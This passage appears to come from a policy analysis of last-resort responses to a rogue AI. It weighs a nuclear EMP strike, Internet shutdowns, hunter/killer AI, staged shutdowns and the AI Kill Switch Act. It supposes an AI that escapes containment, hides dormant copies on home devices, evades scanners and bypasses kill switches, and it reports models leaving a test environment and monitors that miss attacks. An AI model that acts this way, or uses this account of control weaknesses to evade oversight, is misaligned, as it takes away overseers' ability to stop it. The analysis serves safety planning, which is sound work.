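The pulse probably wouldn't prevent other nuclear powers from firing back. Graham told the House Armed Services Committee that the United States had designed its missiles, their bases and its strategic communications to work through fields of about the benchmark strength. If other nuclear powers have done the same, they could still retaliate after the pulse. If they haven't, their leaders would be under pressure to launch before they lost the ability. The detonations would also have to come at intervals, so a government whose grid had just failed would see more missiles on the way.

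Retaliation isn't certain. Bartlett recalled a Russian politician, Vladimir Lukin, telling American congressmen in 1999 that Russia could shut down their power grid with a missile launched from the sea, "with no fear of retaliation". But Lukin was angry, and he was describing a single missile, whose origin might be hard to prove. Nobody would doubt who had fired 150 missiles. A government might also hesitate to retaliate for an attack that had killed few people directly, but it would be facing a national blackout and might expect further attacks.

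A smaller attack over American territory alone would be less provocative, but it would not affect copies of the AI abroad. The pulse would also cross the border, since a single burst at an altitude of 100 km exposes about 4 million square kilometres.

Another obstacle is the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which prohibits its parties, including the United States and Russia, from carrying out nuclear weapon tests "or any other nuclear explosion" in the atmosphere, in outer space or under water. China never joined. The American government said in 1963 that the treaty did not restrict the use of nuclear weapons in war, but an attack on an AI in countries with which the United States was at peace would be hard to justify under that exception. A party may withdraw if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, but it must give three months' notice, which is too slow for a crisis.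 The treaty would hardly stop a government that expected extinction, but it would give other countries one more reason to see the launches as an act of aggression.

### What a warning would have to achieve

Vermeer asks for "credible signaling of intent". Russia and China would need evidence that the AI was real and as dangerous as the United States claimed, and some assurance that no warhead would hit their forces. A statement that the missiles were aimed at an AI would not be enough, since a government planning a first strike would say the same thing. Russia and China would also have to accept the loss of much of their own electricity and explain it to their populations. And they would have to trust American messages while an AI skilled at hacking might be forging or blocking them.

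The risk of retaliation might be lower if each nuclear power carried out the detonations over its own territory, or if governments shared target lists and put observers in each other's command centres. Leaders would also need lines of communication that kept working after the pulse. Setting this up would take years of negotiation before any crisis, and rivals would have to discuss how they protect their nuclear forces.

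The risk of retaliation undercuts the main attraction of the pulse, which is that one country can use it quickly and without permission. If the United States acts alone, it risks nuclear war, but getting the other nuclear powers to agree first would probably be slow. Governments that trusted each other enough to permit nuclear explosions overhead could presumably also agree to switch off their own data centres, which would do far less damage.

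### An illustration with invented numbers

A simple calculation shows how bad the situation would have to be before a strike made sense. Let *d* be the chance of ruin without a strike, *s* the chance that the strike stops the AI, and *r* the chance that the strike itself brings ruin, for example through nuclear war. The calculation assumes the three are independent.

Without the strike, the chance of survival is 1 − *d*. With it, humanity must avoid ruin from the strike, which has a probability of 1 − *r*. It must also avoid ruin from the AI, whose probability has fallen from *d* to *d*(1 − *s*). The chance of survival is then (1 − *r*)(1 − *d* + *ds*). This is greater than 1 − *d* only if:

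*d*/(1 − *d*) > *r*/(*s*(1 − *r*))

Suppose *s* is 0.2 and *r* is 0.3. These numbers are invented, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones. The right-hand side is 0.3/0.14, or about 2.14, so *d* must exceed about 0.68. If ruin were 90 percent likely without the strike, launching would raise the chance of survival from 10 percent to almost 20 percent. If ruin were 50 percent likely, launching would lower the chance from 50 percent to 42 percent.

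The threshold depends heavily on these guesses. If the strike had only a 5 percent chance of stopping the AI, *d* would have to exceed about 0.90. If that chance were 20 percent again and the risk from the strike were cut to 10 percent, perhaps because other nuclear powers had agreed to the strike, the threshold would fall to about 0.36.

The calculation omits many things, most importantly deaths in outcomes short of ruin. A strike that killed a billion people but left civilisation standing would count as a complete success. Assuming independence also favours a strike, because a failed one would leave people less able to resist the AI, raising their chance of ruin above *d*. Since doing nothing is not the only alternative to a strike, *d* should be the chance of ruin after every milder measure has been tried.

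The calculation also assumes that the alarm is correct. If officials are 75 percent sure that they face a rogue AI, and a real one would have a 90 percent chance of causing ruin, then the chance of ruin is at most about 68 percent, which is right at the threshold. There is also a 25 percent chance that they would be blacking out much of the world in response to a foreign cyberattack or a mistake.

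## How the pulse compares with an Internet shutdown, AI tools and local shutdowns

A government would have little reason to set off a pulse until milder measures had failed or clearly would fail, so the case for HEMP depends partly on how good those measures are. Vermeer examined two that might also work worldwide, an Internet shutdown and AI tools, and found serious problems with both. The local measures he left out do far less damage, but they work only on machines that people can find and control.

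### Three ways to shut down the Internet

An Internet shutdown would contain a rogue AI but seriously harm people, because banks, emergency services, traffic control, armed forces and utility control systems use the same network. The Internet also has no single off switch, because engineers built it to reroute traffic when a path fails. Vermeer considers three ways to shut it down, which a government could combine.

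One way to shut down the Internet is to interfere with routing. The Internet consists of about 200,000 separately run networks, by Vermeer's figure, and each uses the Border Gateway Protocol to tell its neighbours which addresses it can reach. If the companies that own the worldwide backbone all withdrew these announcements together, almost the whole Internet would become unreachable. But the United States would have to control nearly all of those companies at once, and most of them are probably based abroad. Monitoring systems would detect the change and might reverse it automatically. Pressure on the American companies alone might cut the United States off from the rest of the world, but copies of the AI elsewhere would keep running. Even a complete withdrawal could fail, because a capable AI might set up new routes through machines it controlled.

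Vermeer thinks the domain name system, which translates the names of websites into numerical addresses, might be an easier target. Twelve organisations run the 13 root servers at the top of the system. Nine are based in the United States and the others in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan, so Washington would need the cooperation of only three friendly countries. Shutting down the root servers would take effect gradually, because many other servers keep copies of their records. He expects most lookups to fail after about a day.

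He answers his own suggestion by noting that an AI can use the numerical addresses directly. People need names because they can't remember long numbers, but software can. The easiest method to carry out is therefore also the one that would hurt people most relative to the AI. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, makes this objection to Internet shutdowns in general in his newsletter, *Import AI 436*. HEMP has the same weakness under Vermeer's third condition.

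Physical disconnection would be harder for an AI to get round. It would mean disabling the landing points of undersea cables and the exchange points, which are the buildings where networks connect. There are more than 600 active or planned cables and more than 1,000 exchange points. A small share of them carry most of the traffic, so a partial effort could stop much of it. Full disconnection would require thousands of people at hundreds of sites and nearly unanimous agreement among governments. Even then, some traffic would move to satellites and to the private networks of large technology companies. Vermeer considers it impossible to disconnect the whole Internet physically in time to counter a rogue AI.

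A partial shutdown could still slow the AI's spread. Suppose a copy of the AI takes up one terabyte, a plausible size for a large model. A connection of 10 gigabits per second could transfer it in about 13 minutes, but a slow satellite link of 10 megabits per second would need more than nine days. The messages that existing copies use to coordinate are tiny by comparison, so a slow link would carry them easily. Cutting the fastest connections might therefore greatly delay new copies while barely interrupting coordination among existing ones. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) similarly argues that an incomplete shutdown can be disruptive, though he thinks the AI would probably continue to spread.

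None of these methods removes the AI from the machines it already occupies. People would have to find and delete it by other means and organise the search without the Internet.

### Using AI against AI

Vermeer's other option is to release AI tools that would pursue the rogue AI from machine to machine. He describes two kinds.

Vermeer credits his RAND colleague Edward Geist with the idea of "digital vermin", programs that would spread widely and use up computing power so that the rogue AI had less of it. They would work like the malware that hijacks computers to mine cryptocurrency, except that their calculations would be useless. They would have to modify themselves quickly enough to survive in unfamiliar systems while the AI tried to delete them. Vermeer would ideally include an off switch for use after the crisis, but the AI might find it and use it first. The vermin would also take computing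 power from the machines' owners, including hospitals and utilities, and would not affect a copy of the AI stored on an idle drive.

Hunter/killer AI would try to eradicate the rogue AI by finding and deleting its copies. It would have to break into computers, beat an adaptable opponent and obey people. The first requirement is the least doubtful, because a rogue AI that had hacked its way around the world would already have shown that such break-ins were possible. Vermeer suspects that the other two may be incompatible. A hunter that had to wait for human approval might lose to an opponent that did not. Giving it as much freedom as its opponent might let it escape control too, and its makers would have designed it to spread.

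A government could give the hunter whole data centres, while the rogue AI might have to rely on scattered devices whose owners were trying to remove it. If an AI's ability depends on its computing power, this advantage could make up for the restrictions that keep the hunter under control. However, the advantage would be greatest against a weak opponent, and Vermeer tells the designers of a hunter to assume that the rogue AI has significant computing resources. In his extreme case, it is already deeply embedded in key systems.

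He nevertheless judges that AI tools appear "relatively more likely to be effective" than the other options, though he calls them highly speculative. Nate Soares, co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, told Vox that he was "heartened" to see people in national security take up the subject. He broadly agreed with the article's conclusions but was even more sceptical that AI could keep other AI in check. Clark also doubts this option. He argues that a tool strong enough to match a rogue AI would have to be, or depend on, an aligned superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people that reliably does what they want. He finds this "a bit 'deus ex machina'", since anyone who had such a system would already have solved most of the problem.

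A more limited tool could avoid the dilemma because it would not need freedom to act or spread. Cloud companies could run a scanner that, like antivirus software, recognises the rogue AI's files and reports them to a person. But it would reach only machines whose owners agreed to use it, and an AI that altered or encrypted its files might evade it. Clark doubts that any version short of superintelligence would work. His doubt seems well founded for an AI hiding all over the world, but less so for one confined to the machines of a few cooperative companies.

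### Which option to use first

The table includes two of the local measures that Vermeer set aside. He doesn't rate how reversible each option is, so the reversibility column is based on how each measure works.

| Option | Aim | Main obstacle | Collateral damage | Reversibility | Need for other states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HEMP | Eradication, or at least containment | Shielding and scattered copies | Extreme, with a risk of nuclear war | Low | None to launch, but their consent would reduce the risk of retaliation |
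| Internet: routing | Containment | Simultaneous control of backbone companies | Severe | High | High |
| Internet: domain names | Containment | AI can use numerical addresses | Severe | High | Low, with three operators abroad |
| Internet: exchange points and cables | Partial containment | Too many alternative paths | Severe | High if unplugged, low if destroyed | Very high |
| Digital vermin | Containment | Must outcompete the AI | Uncertain, as they slow ordinary computers too | Uncertain | None to release, but they would enter computers abroad |
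| Hunter/killer AI | Eradication | Must be both strong and controllable | Uncertain, and catastrophic if it escapes control | Uncertain | None to release, but it would enter computers abroad |
| Cutting power to data centres | Containment | Finding the right sites | Local or regional | High | Needed for sites abroad |
| Company shutdown | Containment | Company must control the hardware | Mostly loss of service to customers | High | Needed for companies abroad |

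Since no option is reliable alone, Vermeer suggests using them in layers. In his example, a government would first use AI tools to attack the rogue AI directly, then shut down the Internet to limit further spread and coordination, and finally use HEMP.

Gruetzemacher would contain the AI first and use AI tools afterwards to clear out what remained. He argues that stopping the AI is urgent and that the tools can't cut off its computers, networks or power as quickly as a shutdown can. Before a shutdown, a tool sent to hunt the AI can travel over the Internet, but so can the AI. After the shutdown, the AI has trouble escaping, but people might have to carry the tool to each isolated network by hand. Gruetzemacher's order seems safer against an AI that can copy itself in minutes.

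Keeping HEMP as a last resort is sensible given the damage it would do, but Vermeer's account of when to use it is harder to accept. He reserves it for cases where everything else has failed, "especially" where the AI has a strong physical presence. An Internet shutdown does little to a factory or robot that can work offline, so it makes sense to look for a measure that damages equipment. But earlier in the same paper, he says that shielded robots might let the AI survive a pulse.

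Both points can be true, but only in a narrow range of cases. A pulse might seriously harm an AI that relied on the public grid, ordinary factories and unprotected robots, but it would do much less to one with shielded robots and its own power supply. Even unshielded robots might be hard to stop if they were compact and ran on batteries, since Savage and colleagues expected most cars to keep working after a pulse. An AI that had spent years building up a physical presence would also have had time to protect it, and published guidelines explain how. A pulse would therefore work best against an AI whose physical presence was new or poorly protected, but that AI might also be the easiest to fight by cutting its power or striking its factories.

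Vermeer told Vox that he thinks an AI catastrophe on the scale of extinction is improbable, but that a loss of control is likely enough to prepare for. He said that "we have only bad options left to us" against a malevolent AI that has spread around the world. Clark concludes from the paper that humanity could expect to lose if it had to fight such an AI with its present means.

### Shutdowns in stages

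Gruetzemacher reviewed Vermeer's paper for RAND and published his own framework about six months later, in May 2026. It gives much more attention to the shutdowns that Vermeer excluded. Gruetzemacher sorts responses into three classes according to how much infrastructure they disrupt:

- Class 0 measures affect no more than a single data centre. Examples are closer monitoring and the isolation of one system.
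- Class 1 measures restrict critical infrastructure, for instance by closing groups of data centres, dividing networks or disabling robots.
- Class 2 measures shut down critical infrastructure over a wide area, including electricity, and accept catastrophic harm to prevent something worse.

A government should move to a higher class only when the damage from the AI is roughly as great as the damage the response would do. If the AI is actively resisting, each step should stay in force until investigators have verified that the threat is gone. For accidents, such as many AI systems interacting too quickly for people to supervise, Gruetzemacher prefers automatic circuit breakers like those that halt stock trading when prices fall sharply. He considers circuit breakers generally unsuitable for Class 2, where a false alarm could be disastrous.

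HEMP appears in this framework only in a footnote, as a possible way to bring about Class 2 conditions. The same footnote covers what should happen if nobody can reach the people who control the infrastructure. This suggests that the pulse's purpose is to cut the power when the operators can't or won't. It would be a poor substitute for their switches, though, because it might also damage the grid.

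Gruetzemacher's most useful addition is his account of what has to happen after containment. A contained AI may leave dormant copies behind. He imagines one that hides pieces of itself on home devices, with a small program that monitors the news and reassembles the AI when restrictions begin to ease. If authorities restored services without removing such copies, the crisis could start again from nearly the same point. He therefore wants authorities to neutralise the threat first, which might mean keeping networks off after the power returns. The surest method would be to replace all the network and computing equipment, but he doubts any government would do this unless the disaster had been close to existential.

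The same work would be necessary after a pulse, but an orderly shutdown would leave investigators with far better tools for it.

The other half of the framework is resilience, which includes two kinds of preparation. The first would keep people in physical control. For example, power plants could have manual shutdown controls that no hacker could override, and the hardware of autonomous robots could require regular authorisation from people. People could then cut an AI's power without destroying the grid, so they would have much less reason to consider a nuclear pulse.

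The second kind would use emergency food supplies, stocks of medicine and backup power to reduce the harm that a shutdown does to people. Leaders who knew their country could get through a month without the Internet would be more willing to turn it off when they had to. Gruetzemacher adds that this willingness could deter an AI from attempting a takeover, but that would require the AI to weigh its chances and believe the threat. Less harmful shutdowns could also tempt leaders to act on weak evidence, although a mistaken shutdown would do less damage.

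He says resilience is politically easier than slowing AI development. That may be right for food reserves, which are useful in many disasters, but he acknowledges that no state has acted on the research into feeding people after a catastrophe. He also lists the lack of any discussion of international coordination as a major limitation. This is a large gap because no country could manage a widely spread AI alone without violating other countries' sovereignty.

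### The AI Kill Switch Act

A bill before the U.S. Congress, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would give the government a much more targeted power. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. The bill would cover AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, if the company offering them earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. These companies would have to be able to stop a model from running, cut off its users and shut it down.

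After a serious incident, the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to act in proportion to the danger. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but it would have to obey in the meantime or face penalties of up to $20 million a day. It would also have to preserve the model's weights, the files that contain the trained model, for investigators to examine. The bill is therefore meant to contain the AI, and at least one copy would still exist.

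The government has already used a less suitable law to take powerful models offline. According to Lieu, the Commerce Department used an export control directive in June 2026 to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most powerful models over fears about cyberattacks. He argues that officials had to improvise because they had no options between doing nothing and a complete shutdown. The episode also shows that a shutdown can be simple when a company still controls its model and complies.

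In late November 2026, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended, and House Democrats had just elected him chair of their caucus.

CyberScoop's opinion article *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes* objects that a compulsory off switch is a deliberate weakness that attackers would try to exploit. The Clipper Chip, a 1993 encryption device, gave the US government guaranteed access to private communications, and researchers found a serious flaw in it within a year. The comparison is imperfect, as the article partly admits. The bill would let the government order a company to use a switch but not operate one itself, and companies can already turn off their own servers. But the concern is reasonable where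 banks or power grids depend on an AI model, because an attacker who gained control of the switch could disrupt all of them at once. The bill would require the department to consider this risk and the use of backup systems.

The bill's definition of an incident also excludes events during "red-teaming or other structured testing". This could exclude the Hugging Face breach, which began in a test that involved an unreleased model. Lawyers could argue that the test ended when the models left their controlled environment, but the bill doesn't settle the point.

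Against a rogue AI of the kind Vermeer describes, the order's more basic limit is that it goes to a company. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) points out that the measure relies on private companies to cooperate and that future models may be able to bypass a kill switch. Even a fully cooperative company could not reach copies on machines it does not control.

A targeted shutdown therefore depends on early detection. Axios reports that OpenAI now expects its staff to pause a suspicious agent unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. The company says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. But in ten trials with 40 simulated attacks, Anthropic's monitoring system missed the same 20 attacks every time and caught only eight every time.
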